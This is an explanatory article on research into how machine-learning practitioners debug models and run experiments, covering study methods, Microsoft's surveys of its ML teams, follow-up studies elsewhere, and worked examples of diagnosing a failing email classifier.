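# How machine-learning practitioners debug models and run experiments: what interview and observation studies show

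## What are these studies, and how do they gather evidence?

Studies of machine-learning practice examine how people build, test and repair machine-learning systems. The researchers come mainly from software engineering and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. They interview practitioners, send them questionnaires, watch them work and read the records they leave behind. A practitioner is anyone whose job includes building, testing or maintaining machine-learning models, such as a data scientist, machine-learning engineer or applied researcher. Much of the research focuses on model debugging and experiments. Model debugging means finding out why a trained model behaves badly and correcting it, whether the cause lies in code, data, labels, training or evaluation. An experiment is a deliberate change to the data, features, model or training, followed by a measurement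 of its effect.

There were few studies of machine-learning practitioners at first. An early one, by Patel, Fogarty and colleagues (2008), *Examining Difficulties Software Developers Encounter in the Adoption of Statistical Machine Learning*, combined interviews with laboratory observation. By 2019, when Saleema Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft published a study of the company's own machine-learning teams, papers on the subject were appearing steadily. In the related field of machine-learning testing, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) collected 144 papers going back to 2007 in *Machine Learning Testing* and found that 85% had appeared since 2016. That figure is only a rough guide to when interest in practitioners grew quickly, because most of those papers concern testing techniques rather than the people who use them.

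### How a model is trained, tuned and tested

A machine-learning model gets its rules from examples rather than from a programmer. To build a model that sorts a company's incoming email into complaints and everything else, for example, somebody collects old messages and attaches the right category, or label, to each one. Every message also has features, measurable properties such as its length or the words in it. A learning program goes through these training data, compares the model's predictions with the labels, and adjusts the numbers inside the model to bring the predictions closer to the labels. Practitioners call the measure of the remaining error the loss, and they watch it fall during training. Few of them write all of this from scratch, because frameworks such as PyTorch and scikit-learn supply the standard algorithms.

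Hyperparameters are settings that the practitioner chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment is. To tune them, the practitioner trains several versions of the model and compares their scores on validation data, a set of examples kept out of training. The practitioner saves another set, the test data, until the end to represent the messages the model will receive in use.

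Zhang and colleagues define the correctness of a model as the probability that its answer *h(x)* matches the true answer *c(x)* for a case *x* drawn from future data. Nobody has the future data, so practitioners estimate that probability by the share of *m* test cases that the model gets right:

$$\hat{E}(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{I}\big(h(x_i)=y_i\big)$$

The symbol 𝕀 equals 1 when the model's answer agrees with the label *y* and 0 when it does not. The estimate can be misleading if the test cases do not resemble future ones or if the labels are wrong. Practitioners call the labels ground truth, but these are only the answers they treat as correct, and some may be wrong. The estimate is also an average, which can hide poor performance on some kinds of cases, so practitioners often score slices separately. A slice is a subset of cases that share a property, such as all the emails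 from one customer. Data leakage can also make scores misleading. It occurs when training or testing draws on information that will not be available when the model is in use. If staff moved complaints into a special folder after reading them, and the folder's name stayed in the data, the email model would score very well in testing and then fail on new mail, which nobody has filed yet.

Some faults appear only after release. A team can look for them with an A/B test, in which some customers get the old model and others the new one.

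### Why debugging a model differs from debugging a program

A faulty model usually keeps running and returns answers that look normal, though more of them are wrong, whereas a broken program often crashes or prints an error message. Ordinary software can also be silently wrong, but its programmers can normally check an output against a specification. Software testers call the source of the expected answer an oracle. Machine learning mostly lacks one because, as Zhang and colleagues note, citing earlier work by Davis and Weyuker, nobody would need to write such programs if the right answers were already known.

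In practice, labels stand in for the missing oracle, and companies often buy them from outside labelling firms. Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, points out that the data then act as the oracle but may misrepresent the problem, so a learning algorithm without bugs can still produce the wrong behaviour. In the email example, a mislabelled complaint counts as an error for every model that classifies it correctly. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) describes a partial substitute for an oracle, in which testers feed the same inputs to several systems with the same specification and look for disagreement. This method requires several runs and misses mistakes that the systems share.

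Faults are also hard to find because machine learning has more places where they can occur, as Zayd Enam argues in *Why is machine learning 'hard'?*, an essay drawn partly on his own experience. Ordinary software can go wrong in the design of the algorithm or in its implementation. Machine learning adds the data and the model itself (a model that can only draw straight boundaries will fail on a problem with curved ones, even if the code is correct). If each of these can fail in *n* ways, an ordinary programmer faces *n*² combinations and a machine-learning practitioner faces *n*⁴. With ten ways each, that is 100 combinations versus 10,000. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody searches the combinations one by one. Practitioners use clues such as a plot of the loss to rule out most of them. But clues can mislead, because faults in one component show up as symptoms in another. According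 to Zhang and colleagues, low accuracy typically results from a combination of the training data, the learning program and sometimes the framework.

A programmer who changes a line of ordinary code can often see the result at once, but training a model may take hours or days. Enam observes that developers respond by running several experiments at the same time, so they cannot use the result of one to design the next. A poor choice of experiment can therefore waste a lot of time, which is much of the reason for studying how practitioners choose.

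### Five kinds of evidence

Suppose the email model has been getting worse, and an engineer decides to correct the labels on 2,000 old messages instead of training a larger model. A researcher can study that decision in five main ways.

The most common method is the semi-structured interview, in which the interviewer prepares topics but is free to follow up. It is the most direct way to learn what an engineer was thinking, including which other explanations she considered, why she distrusted the labels, and whether a deadline played a part. But interviews produce self-reports, meaning what people say they do as opposed to what a recording, log or measurement shows. *Studying Software Engineers* (Lethbridge, Sim and Singer, 2005), a guide to field methods, warns that self-reports tend to be unreliable because people often misremember past events. An earlier version of the guide, *Software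 Anthropology*, describes software engineers who reported in a questionnaire that reading documentation took up a good deal of their time, though researchers hardly saw anyone do it in 40 hours of observation. People remember what was meaningful or annoying, so the engineers could have been wrong without lying. An account given months later may also make a decision seem tidier than it was.

Surveys also rely on self-report, but they reach far more people, in many places, at little cost. A survey could estimate how many engineers say they check labels before trying a larger model. It could not easily establish what a particular engineer meant by "check", because no interviewer is there to ask. Return rates can be low, and a large sample may still be unrepresentative. Lethbridge and colleagues observe that software engineering lacks good demographic information about its workforce, which makes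 it hard to know whom a sample represents.

In a contextual inquiry, the researcher watches people do a realistic task and questions them as they work. Our engineer might scroll through misclassified emails, stop at one, and explain why it bothers her. She gives her reason within seconds instead of recalling it months later, and the researcher can see what prompted it. But a visit covers only a short stretch of work, while a decision in machine learning may unfold over weeks of training runs. Observation can also change how people behave, which is known as the Hawthorne effect. An engineer who is being watched may inspect her data more carefully than usual.

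Laboratory observation gives up realism for control. The researcher sets the same task for every participant, often asks them to think aloud, and may plant a fault in the model beforehand. Planting a fault lets the researcher check whether a participant found it, which an interviewer can seldom do. But the task has to fit into an hour or two, the data are unfamiliar, and participants can't ask a colleague how the data were labeled, so success in a session is weak evidence about how they would handle a month-long investigation at work.

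The remaining source is logs of work, such as code histories, records of training runs, shared notebooks and files that tools write automatically. Logs can cover long periods and many people, and they do not depend on memory. A log could show that the engineer changed 2,000 labels on a Tuesday and retrained the model the next day, but it would not show that she
considered a larger model and never trained it. Lethbridge and colleagues say that researchers can infer some of people's thinking from their behaviour but must confirm those inferences by asking them. They advise combining methods so that the weaknesses of one do not determine the result.

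### From transcripts to themes

An hour-long interview produces many pages of transcript, which researchers have to reduce to findings. They usually do this by coding, which means attaching a short tag to each relevant passage, such as "suspects the labels" or "asks a domain expert". They then group related tags, or codes, under broader themes, such as "looking for the fault in the data first". In many projects, two people code the same transcripts and discuss where they differ.

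Most authors who say how many interviews are enough appeal to saturation, the point at which further interviews bring up no new issues. Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, reviewed 23 articles that had tested the idea. Apart from a few extreme cases, the tests with interview data reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews. Studies of machine-learning practitioners may need more. Fourteen of the 16 articles that used comparable real data dealt mostly with health topics, and most of their samples were homogeneous, such as patients with one disease. Practitioners at a bank, a hospital and a games studio have less in common. *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis*, a review with a wider scope, suggests 9 interviews for identifying themes and 24 for understanding what they mean.

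Authors often claim saturation without explaining how they established it, as Hennink and Kaiser complain. In *To saturate or not to saturate?*, Braun and Clarke object that the tests for saturation assume themes already exist in the data. They argue that, at least in the interpretive kind of analysis they practise, a researcher produces themes by interpreting the data, and another researcher could produce different ones. If so, there is no fixed set of themes to exhaust. Even for a reader who finds this view too strong, "we reached saturation" is best read as meaning that these researchers, asking these questions of these people, stopped adding codes.

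Most of the interview studies have between about 10 and 30 participants. If a share *p* of practitioners has a certain habit, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen participants has it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a habit that one practitioner in ten has, this chance is 65% with 10 participants and 96% with 30. Fugard and Potts (2015), in *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*, ask for two instances instead of one, and calculate that 29 participants give an 80% chance of finding them. Hennink and Kaiser object to such formulas because qualitative researchers seldom draw random samples or know beforehand how common a theme is. Their objection is fair when planning a study, but the arithmetic still explains why a small sample can reveal an uncommon practice.

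One credible account in an interview is enough to establish that a practice exists, but estimating how common it is requires logs or a survey with a defensible sample. Suppose that 6 of 20 interviewees describe correcting labels before they try a larger model. Even if the 20 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to about 50%. Interviewees are rarely a random sample, since researchers often recruit through their own contacts or inside one company. Semi-structured interviews also vary in what they cover, so the other 14 may do the same thing and never have had occasion to mention it.

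### Experimental judgment and unwritten knowledge

Experimental judgment is the hardest thing to study with any of these methods. It is the ability to decide what to test, what a result means and when to stop, and practitioners often call it intuition. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the name "tacit knowledge" to abilities that people have but cannot put into words, such as riding a bicycle, and the term now describes much scientific and technical skill. It covers two different things: merely unwritten knowledge, which could be put into words for others to use but has not been, and uncodifiable skill, which even the best written instructions do not pass on.

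The distinction owes much to the sociologist Harry Collins and his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, Collins describes some knowledge as tacit "for no deep reason". It may be that someone is keeping a secret, or that an expert does not realise what a newcomer needs to hear. He calls this relational tacit knowledge, and it corresponds closely to knowledge that is merely unwritten. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Science may explain it in principle, but reading the explanation will not keep a beginner upright. Collective tacit knowledge depends on taking part in the life of a group, and Collins thinks that nobody will be able to spell it out in the foreseeable future. In his example, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but it cannot judge how far a loaf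 may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable.

Some of what machine-learning practitioners learn from experience can easily be written down, as an example from Enam shows. While training neural networks, he noticed that the loss would fall, jump back up, and fall again at regular intervals. After much trial and error, he learned that this pattern often means the training examples have not been properly shuffled, which matters when the algorithm processes them in small batches. He explained this in a few sentences, and anyone who has read them can check the shuffling first.

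It is harder to be confident that a skill can't be written down, because somebody may yet write the instructions. Deciding whether an odd result deserves a week of work is a plausible example. A newcomer can follow a checklist to repeat the run and inspect the data, but which odd results are worth pursuing depends on what the team is trying to find out and what colleagues would accept as an answer. People learn standards of this kind, which Collins describes, by working alongside others.

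According to Collins, the kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to the person who has them, which is a particular problem for interview studies. A practitioner who says "I just had a feeling that it was the data" may be using a rule she could state if pressed, or a skill that no rule would convey, and she would have trouble telling which. A better test would be to ask her to write the rule down and see whether someone else can use it.

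## What did Microsoft's studies find about machine-learning teams?

Starting in 2014, Microsoft researchers interviewed and surveyed the company's employees about their work with data and machine learning, and published the results in three papers. Thomas Zimmermann, Robert DeLine and Andrew Begel worked on all three, so agreement between the papers is weaker evidence than agreement between separate research groups.

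### Who does the work

Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues (2016), in *The Emerging Role of Data Scientists on Software Development Teams*, interviewed 16 people in the summer of 2014, when Microsoft was still defining data science as a career. The researchers could not reliably identify people who did this work by job title, so they used snowball sampling, asking each participant to introduce them to others. They sorted the participants into five working styles. Insight providers analyse data to help managers make decisions, such as whether an upgrade is good enough to release. Modelling specialists build predictive models for other teams, and platform builders make the systems that collect and store the data. Polymaths do all of this themselves, and team leaders run groups of data scientists.

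One story from these interviews shows how a team establishes its ground truth. A modelling specialist was building a detector for anomalies in server data, but nobody had a reliable list of past anomalies to test it against. The specialist and an insight provider went back and forth over which events should have set off an alert, and they were still revising those decisions when the interviews took place. Another participant recalled that in four years nobody had ever brought them a question, so finding one worth answering was part of the job. Both accounts concern experimental judgment, but Kim and colleagues were studying roles and did not examine how people made these choices.

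Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues (2018), in *Data Scientists in Software Teams*, followed up with a questionnaire to 2,397 employees and received 793 replies (33%). Of those who replied, 51% reported building predictive models, and 532 estimated their weekly hours on each of a list of activities. The researchers used an algorithm to group people with similar weeks, and nine groups gave the best fit. The largest group had 156 polymaths, who did some of everything, and the smallest had four people. Another 122 were data preparers, who spent over 40% of their time finding existing data and preparing it. Two groups contained a total of 95 "moonlighters", mostly engineers and programme managers, who spent about half their time on data science in one group and about a fifth in the other.

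These groups are approximate. The researchers ran many statistical comparisons between them without correcting for the number of tests, and they advise readers to check any difference on other data. Still, the jobs vary enough to affect any survey of this population. A platform builder and a data preparer will probably give different answers when asked what is hardest about machine learning, so the overall result depends on how many of each reply.

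### Fourteen interviews and 551 questionnaires

In *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019) studied teams that build products with machine learning. They began with 14 semi-structured interviews, again using snowball sampling. The sampling started with leaders of teams with long experience, such as the one behind the search engine Bing, leaders of products in which AI was prominent, and people who ran the company's internal training. Nine of the 14 interviewees were managers, who can explain how a team organises its work but may not have debugged a model for years.

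The researchers used topics from the interviews to write a questionnaire, which they sent to 4,195 members of internal mailing lists on AI and machine learning. They received 551 replies, a response rate of 13.1%, though they report it as 13.6%. Only 21% of the respondents were managers, which helps to balance the interviews. But people who join such a mailing list and complete a long questionnaire may be more interested in the subject than their colleagues, and nothing is known about the roughly 3,600 people who didn't reply.

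All of Amershi and colleagues' findings come from what people said in interviews or wrote in a questionnaire. The researchers did not watch any team at work, although their abstract describes the project as "observing software teams". Between two and four researchers sorted the answers to each open question into categories, and Amershi and colleagues then picked out the challenges they judged essential.

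### Nine stages and the loops between them

Amershi and colleagues describe machine-learning work as a workflow of nine stages. A team building the email model would start with model requirements, deciding whether machine learning suits the problem and what type of model to use. It would next collect old messages, remove the unusable ones, label the rest and choose features. Then it would train a model, evaluate it, deploy it in the company's mail system and monitor it for mistakes.

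Teams usually repeat some stages. After evaluation or monitoring they may return to any earlier stage, and during training they may go back to the features. If the email model failed on messages about a new product, for example, the team might collect more of those messages, relabel the ones it had, or decide that it had chosen the wrong type of model. The workflow includes no advice on which of the six earlier stages to return to when a model does badly in evaluation.

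The researchers took the nine stages from a workflow already in common use at Microsoft and built the questionnaire around it, rather than deriving the stages from the study's data. The workflow resembles older process models for data mining. Respondents estimated their weekly hours for each stage and had a box for anything missing, but they had little opportunity to divide up their work in some other way.

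### How the complaints change with experience

One open question on the form was "What challenges do you and your team face when working with AI?" The researchers divided 308 respondents into three roughly equal groups by their years of personal experience with AI. For each group, they ranked the challenges by how often respondents mentioned them. The table gives some of these rankings, with equal ranks for ties.

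| Challenge | Rank, low experience | Rank, medium | Rank, high | Mentions, high compared with low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data availability, collection, cleaning and management | 1 | 1 | 1 | +60% |
| Education and training | 1 | 5 | 9 | −78% |
| End-to-end pipeline support | 4 | 2 | 4 | +41% |
| Integrating AI into larger systems | 5 | 16 | 13 | −62% |
| AI tools | 9 | 3 | 2 | +193% |
| Scale | 10 | 4 | 3 | +210% |
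| Model evolution, evaluation and deployment | 15 | 6 | 4 | +276% |

Data problems rank first in every experience group, tied with education among the least experienced. Education falls to ninth among the most experienced. Model evolution, evaluation and deployment, which covers keeping a model working as its data and settings change, rises from 15th in the least experienced group to fourth in the most experienced, which mentions it nearly four times as often. The rankings count mentions and don't measure severity, so a rarely mentioned problem could still do more harm than a common one, for example by making a project fail.

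Amershi and colleagues think it "very likely" that experienced people get the harder engineering tasks, while newcomers work on easier problems until they have learned more. This is plausible, but the table has other possible explanations. Newcomers may face the same deployment problems without recognising them. For example, a newcomer who doesn't know that a model can get worse after release won't list this as a challenge. The experienced group may also contain a different mix of jobs, with more modelling specialists and fewer moonlighters. And since everyone answered at about the same time, the table compares different people rather than following the same people through their careers. Surveying the same people again two years later, or comparing newcomers and veterans on the same tasks, would help to separate these explanations.

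The researchers also used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of mentioning a challenge vary with one characteristic when others are held constant. They included personal and team experience with AI, total work experience, the number of current AI projects and formal education in AI, but not job role. They report five significant coefficients. One of these, −0.18, shows that more personal AI experience is associated with lower odds of mentioning education and training as a challenge. If experience is measured in years, each additional year multiplies those odds by *e*^−0.18, or about 0.84.

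None of the five coefficients concerns model evolution, evaluation and deployment, so the regression does not support the most striking rise in rank in the table. Some of the five may also be due to chance. The ranks go down to at least 21st, and if the researchers fitted a regression for each of 21 challenges, they estimated 105 coefficients. About three of those would reach *p* < 0.03 by chance, and the researchers do not mention correcting for this. Their most secure result is that people on teams with more AI experience mention tools more often (*p* < 0.001).

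### Data, reuse and entanglement

From these answers and from discussions with experts around the company, Amershi and colleagues conclude that machine learning differs from earlier kinds of software in three fundamental ways.

Keeping track of data takes more effort than keeping track of code. Programmers have mature tools for recording each version of their code, and they write specifications for the interfaces between programs. Datasets rarely come with an equivalent description, and their structure can change several times a day. Suppose that customers filled in the "priority" column in a set of email data until March, and staff filled it in afterwards. An engineer who assembled the data alone can remember this. On a large project, someone unaware of the change will train a model on both halves. Amershi and colleagues call such unwritten details "tribal knowledge" and warn that maintaining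 it can become a burden as projects grow. One sentence in a file would preserve the detail about the "priority" column. They recommend standard data sheets for recording such information, and some Microsoft teams already tag each model with the versions of the data and code used to build it.

Models are also harder to reuse than code. A programmer can copy a library and edit it with the skills she already has. A trained model consists of an algorithm and a large set of learned numbers that nobody can usefully change by hand. The model is easy to use on similar data, but using it on a different kind of data may require collecting a new dataset and retraining it. That can take as much work and expertise as building the original.

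The remaining difference is component entanglement, which earlier work on the hidden difficulties of maintaining machine-learning systems also describes. In ordinary software, programmers divide a system into modules so that one team can improve its part without disturbing the others. Learned components can affect one another even when their code is separate, so improving one can make the whole system worse.

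For example, suppose the company's customers write in several languages. One model translates their emails into English, and the complaint model sorts the translations. The translator garbles 100 out of 1,000 emails, but in regular ways (it always renders one word for "refund" as "return", say), and the complaint model's training data included such translations. The complaint model classifies 95% of the 900 good translations correctly and 80% of the garbled ones, which makes 855 + 80 = 935 correct answers. A better translator garbles only 60 emails, but in ways that were not in the complaint model's training data. The complaint model still classifies 95% of the 940 good translations correctly, but only 30% of the garbled ones, which makes 893 + 18 = 911. The accuracy of the whole system falls from 93.5% to 91.1%, even though the translator's error rate falls from 10% to 6%.

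If *e* is the share of garbled translations, *a* the complaint model's accuracy on sound translations and *b* its accuracy on garbled ones, the accuracy of the whole system is

$$A = (1-e)\,a + e\,b$$

A lower *e* raises *A* as long as *a* and *b* stay the same and *a* is larger than *b*. In the example, *b* fell from 0.8 to 0.3, which outweighed the gain from the lower *e*. If the team retrained the complaint model on the new translations and brought *b* back to 0.8, the system would get 941 emails right, more than it ever had. So the owners of the two models have to coordinate their releases, as Amershi and colleagues advise.

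The arithmetic proves that entanglement can happen, but not how often, and the researchers do not report how many of their informants had encountered it.

### A maturity index and its circular test

Amershi and colleagues also wanted a way to measure how well developed a team's practices are. They asked each respondent about the two workflow stages on which he or she spent the most time. For each stage, respondents rated their agreement with six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements were that the team has defined goals for the activity, does it consistently, has largely documented it, has mostly automated it, measures how effective it is, and continuously improves it. The maturity index is the average of the six ratings *s*:

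$$M = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} s_i$$

To validate the index, the researchers compared it with answers to another question about how effective the team's practices were, on a scale from poor to excellent. The rank correlation was between 0.50 and 0.76, depending on the stage. They took this as a sign that the index is a valid measure of maturity and effectiveness.

The same person gave both ratings, a moment apart, so their general opinion of the team could have influenced both. In the full questionnaire, Microsoft Research's *Software Engineering and AI*, the effectiveness question is directly above the six statements. Someone who is proud of her team will tend to rate it highly on everything, and someone who is fed up will tend to give it low ratings. If general opinion accounts for 60% of the variance in each rating and the rest is random, the two ratings will have a correlation of 0.6,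 even if opinions of a team are unrelated to how well it works. The results do show that people who describe orderly practices also think their practices are effective. To find out whether they are right, a researcher would need a measure from another source, such as how often the team had to withdraw a released model or how long its faults went unnoticed.

Amershi and colleagues acknowledge that the index has "no objective baseline". They also compared self-rated effectiveness across nine kinds of application and found two groups. They removed the application names and the scale from the published chart for confidentiality, so readers cannot tell which teams rated themselves higher or by how much.

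### Four sentences on debugging

The 2019 paper is broad but has very little on how people find faults in models. Its section on debugging and interpretability is only four sentences long. Amershi and colleagues write that debugging has to deal with errors in what the model has learned as well as mistakes in the code, and that some respondents favour more interpretable models or visualisations of opaque ones. Kaur and colleagues, some of them also at Microsoft, later tested whether practitioners use such tools well. In systems with several models, respondents separate the software into layers to make errors easier to trace. This may work for the code, but entanglement limits how well it can isolate a fault in what the models have learned.

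A respondent quoted on evaluation comes closer to describing a method. When a model does badly on a category of cases, the respondent's team has a person read through the errors and then "hypothesize to figure out problem source". But there is no account of what the hypotheses were, how the team tested them or how many were wrong.

The questionnaire asked how many hours a week people spent on "understanding, diagnosing and fixing errors in learning models and the system as a whole", but the paper does not report the answers. Even a median would have shown whether debugging is a small part of the job or most of it.

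### Do the findings hold outside Microsoft?

The 2019 study surveyed only people who worked with AI, so it had no comparison group for the claim that machine learning differs from other software. Wan, Xia and colleagues supplied one in *How does Machine Learning Change Software Development Practices?* They interviewed 14 people with experience of both kinds of development at three companies in Hangzhou, China, and drew up 80 statements about possible differences. Focus groups removed 49 that seemed unclear or described no obvious difference. In a survey, 98 machine-learning practitioners and 244 other developers then rated each of the remaining 31 statements for their own work. Respondents lived in 26 countries, but 74% were in China.

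Wan and colleagues' survey supported the claim about data. Machine-learning practitioners agreed more strongly than other developers that data processing is important to success, that collecting test data is laborious, and that the available data limit what their software can do. The effects were small, with a Cliff's delta between 0.22 and 0.27. This measure pairs every practitioner with every other developer, then takes the share of pairs in which the practitioner gives the higher rating and subtracts the share in which the practitioner gives the lower one. Zero means that neither group tends to give higher ratings, and 1 means that every practitioner gives a higher rating than every other developer. The largest difference in the survey, 0.45, was for needing knowledge of mathematics and statistics, which fits Amershi and colleagues' view that customising a model takes skills many software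 teams lack.

There was no such support for entanglement. Wan and colleagues' interviewees thought that machine-learning developers care less about keeping components independent, but the two groups in the survey rated the importance of independence almost identically. This does not refute entanglement, because a developer can value independent components and still be unable to achieve them. It would have been better to ask whether changing one component had ever damaged another.

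In the interviews, people described bugs hidden in the data, such as a junior developer's model that scored 99% because the training and test data overlapped. Surprisingly, machine-learning practitioners in the survey were just as likely as other developers to agree that their bugs are usually in the code (delta −0.01). Answers from those who built machine-learning frameworks, where one would expect bugs to be in the code, did not differ significantly from answers from those who built applications. The survey's wording may partly explain the result, since "bug" often means a coding mistake, and practitioners who spend weeks on bad labels may not call them bugs.

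The survey confirmed 11 of the 31 differences that the interviews had suggested. It found no significant difference for 18 and the opposite difference for the other two. For instance, interviewees had said that machine-learning teams use automated testing tools less, but the machine-learning respondents reported using them more. Eleven of 31 is a low rate for statements that had already been through focus groups, especially since Wan and colleagues told respondents the survey's purpose and admit that this may have led respondents to exaggerate. The low rate is a good reason to be careful with the parts of the Microsoft study that rest on 14 interviews.

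Smaller studies suggest that the worst problem depends on the company. Lwakatare, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomy of Software Engineering Challenges for Machine Learning Systems*, conducted 15 interviews and used 12 of them to describe systems at six companies. At a developer of software for automated driving, a manager's main difficulty was building the computing infrastructure to train large models. A company that labelled data for others struggled with annotators who disagreed, and its customers often could not check the labels they received. Several of the companies had data problems, but these were not always the main difficulty.

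Repeating the 2019 survey at another company would be a stronger test. Microsoft has published the complete questionnaire, but nobody appears to have reused it. Researchers at the bank ING repeated a different Microsoft study, in which software engineers had listed 145 questions they would like data scientists to answer. According to *Questions for Data Scientists in Software Engineering* (2020), ING's engineers listed 171, and their core concerns were the same as those at Microsoft, despite some differences between the two organisations. This gives some reason to think that findings from one company can apply at another, but the questions were about software development in general, so the result is weak evidence about machine-learning teams.

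The broadest check on these findings is *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which reviews 50 papers that interviewed or surveyed practitioners, with 947 interviews and 3,811 survey responses in total. Of these papers, 19 reported difficulty testing and debugging models without a specification, 17 reported poor data quality, 11 reported tangled dependencies and other design complexity, and 7 reported trouble keeping track of data versions. So practitioners at many companies have complained about the problems that Amershi and colleagues describe. Their 2019 study itself meets the review's criteria for inclusion, so the counts are not entirely independent of it.

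These numbers don't measure how common or serious the challenges are. A challenge that appears in 17 of the 50 papers does not necessarily affect 34% of practitioners, because the papers asked about different things. A study of fairness, for example, may never have raised data versions. Nahar and colleagues also point out that the papers rarely report which challenges people don't have, so the review could not detect disagreements between papers. It would miss a difference like the one Wan and colleagues found between their interviews and their survey. *The Product Beyond the Model* (2023), a later paper on the same subject, proposes checking such complaints against the code and documents of open-source products, since interviewers rarely see what their participants have built.

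The review is less informative about model debugging and experiments than its size suggests. Nahar and colleagues were interested in whole products, so they left out papers that interviewed only data scientists about their modelling work. They also excluded problems that concern the model alone, such as tuning hyperparameters, from the papers they kept. The largest summary of what practitioners say therefore omits many of the decisions they make while diagnosing a model or planning its next training run.

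## How do practitioners find out why a model fails?

Debugging a model usually takes six steps. A practitioner notices a symptom, narrows it down to the cases where it occurs, thinks of possible causes, tests them, chooses a repair, and checks that the repair hasn't caused problems elsewhere. People often skip steps, especially testing the possible causes. The main evidence on how they do this comes from two interview studies, each with 18 participants, that asked about very different situations.

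### A prepared failure and recollections of real ones

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, gave every participant the same scenario. A company wants to help blind people understand the rooms they are in. An intern, who has since left, built a model that sorts photographs into five types of room, such as kitchens and bedrooms. He collected the training images through Google and adapted a model already trained on a large general collection of pictures. Participants saw the model's test accuracy, some example images with its predictions, and a confusion matrix, which shows how often a model mistakes each class for each of the others. They had to decide whether the company could release the model and, if not, what to improve.

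The researchers had planted several problems in the scenario. The training images were polished photographs of stylish rooms, while users would photograph ordinary rooms with simple cameras. Practitioners call this a distribution shift. The scenario also included objects that the model could use as shortcuts to identify a room. If every living room in the training data has a television and no other room does, the model can learn to recognise televisions instead of living rooms. Finally, the living rooms that the model mistook for bedrooms all had a sofa that looked like a bed.

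All participants had worked for at least three years in industry or public organisations, as data scientists, data engineers or software engineers. Four had built a computer-vision model only a few times, seven had up to four years' experience building them, and seven had more. Each session lasted about an hour.

This design is partway between an interview and a laboratory observation. Since everybody faced the same planted problems, the researchers could see who missed them. But participants had no model to run and no code to read, so they described what they would do and never learned whether it would have worked. They also had no deadline or pressure from a client, which may have made their plans more thorough than what they usually do.

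Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers who looked after models in use in areas such as autonomous vehicles, banking and advertising. The interviews took place by video call in 2021 and 2022 and lasted 45 to 75 minutes. Six of the engineers worked at companies with fewer than 100 employees, six at medium-sized companies, and six at companies with 1,000 or more. The researchers found the first few engineers through professional contacts and later ones through online communities.

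Debugging was only one of six topics in these interviews, and the researchers did not watch anyone work or check the accounts against records. Their findings therefore rely on people's memories of real faults. Balayn and colleagues watched people react to a fault as they encountered it, but the fault was artificial.

### Noticing that something is wrong

The clearest symptom of a failing model is a gap between its accuracy offline, on stored data before release, and its accuracy on live cases. Four of Shankar and colleagues' participants described large gaps immediately after a release. Measuring live accuracy requires the correct answers for live cases, which can be slow to arrive. An engineer at a finance company said that feedback always took at least two weeks and sometimes never came, so a model there could fail for two weeks before anyone could measure how badly.

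Engineers monitor the data going into the model and the predictions coming out. They write automatic checks that send an alert when, for example, a value falls outside its permitted range or too many values are missing. One engineer described data that should have covered 50 states but covered only 40.

Most alerts turn out to be harmless. One participant explained that nobody knows where to set the thresholds, and another estimated that 90% of alerts need no immediate action. Some teams get so many alerts that people stop reading them and can miss a real drop in performance. Turnover makes this worse, because an engineer who inherits a colleague's checks may not know why the colleague chose those limits.

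Engineers often take turns being on call, each responsible for a model's problems for a week or two. At a large advertising company, new engineers would "freak out" during their first two turns because they did not know where to look. The company had them shadow an experienced colleague until they knew the alert patterns. It was also working on a model to decide which alerts to show, based on how often engineers had acted on alerts of each type. If the model works, at least some of what new engineers learn on the job can also be learned from a log of past responses. Shankar and colleagues do not report whether it worked.

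Some failures don't cause any alert or lower any score. Balayn and colleagues distinguish reactive debugging, in which people start from visible errors, from proactive debugging, in which they look for failures they have not yet seen signs of. Their participants mostly debugged reactively. The least experienced did not know the idea of proactive debugging, and about three-quarters of the other 14 discussed it only after the interviewer raised it. Only two people, both experienced, worried about how the model would perform on everyday photographs, which might be much darker than the training images, even though the brief contained strong hints of this problem.

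The other 16 may not have overlooked it. Several said they did not worry about distribution shift because they would try to collect representative training data anyway. Such data would solve the problem, but photographs from blind people's homes are hard to obtain, partly because of privacy.

Participants also disagreed about what counts as a failure. One wanted accuracy above 95% because the users' safety was at stake. Others would have compared the model's performance with that of existing models, or with how often people agree about the same pictures. Some would forgive a mistake that a person might also make, such as confusing a kitchen with a dining room when both contain a table. Nobody had a precise way to decide how serious each type of failure was, so two practitioners with the same confusion matrix could reasonably disagree about whether the model needed debugging.

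### Narrowing the failure to a slice

Once practitioners have found a symptom, they look for the cases that cause it. Six of the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed said they do this by comparing slices of their data.

Suppose the email model that looks for complaints scores 94% on its test data but only 81% on live email. One of its features is the number of complaints the sender has made before, which the system looks up in a customer database. An engineer notices that the lookup fails for 20% of live emails and that the system then fills in a zero. The model classifies only 35% of those emails correctly, compared with 92.5% of the rest. These figures account exactly for the live score:

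$$0.20 \times 35\% + 0.80 \times 92.5\% = 7\% + 74\% = 81\%$$

If the model had been as accurate on the slice as on the other emails, live accuracy would have been 92.5%. So the slice accounts for 11.5 points of the 13-point gap between 94% and 81%. The other 1.5 points need a separate explanation, such as the test emails being slightly easier than the live ones.

The engineer now knows where most of the extra mistakes are, but not whether the missing feature causes them. Emails that lack the feature may differ from the others in some other way. In this example, they all come from the company's new mobile app, which did not exist when the team collected the training and test data.

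The 35% accuracy is also a clue. Tossing a coin to choose between the two categories would get about half of the messages right, so a model that does much worse is probably making the same mistake repeatedly. For example, if 65% of the app messages are complaints and the model labels every message "not a complaint", it will score exactly 35%.

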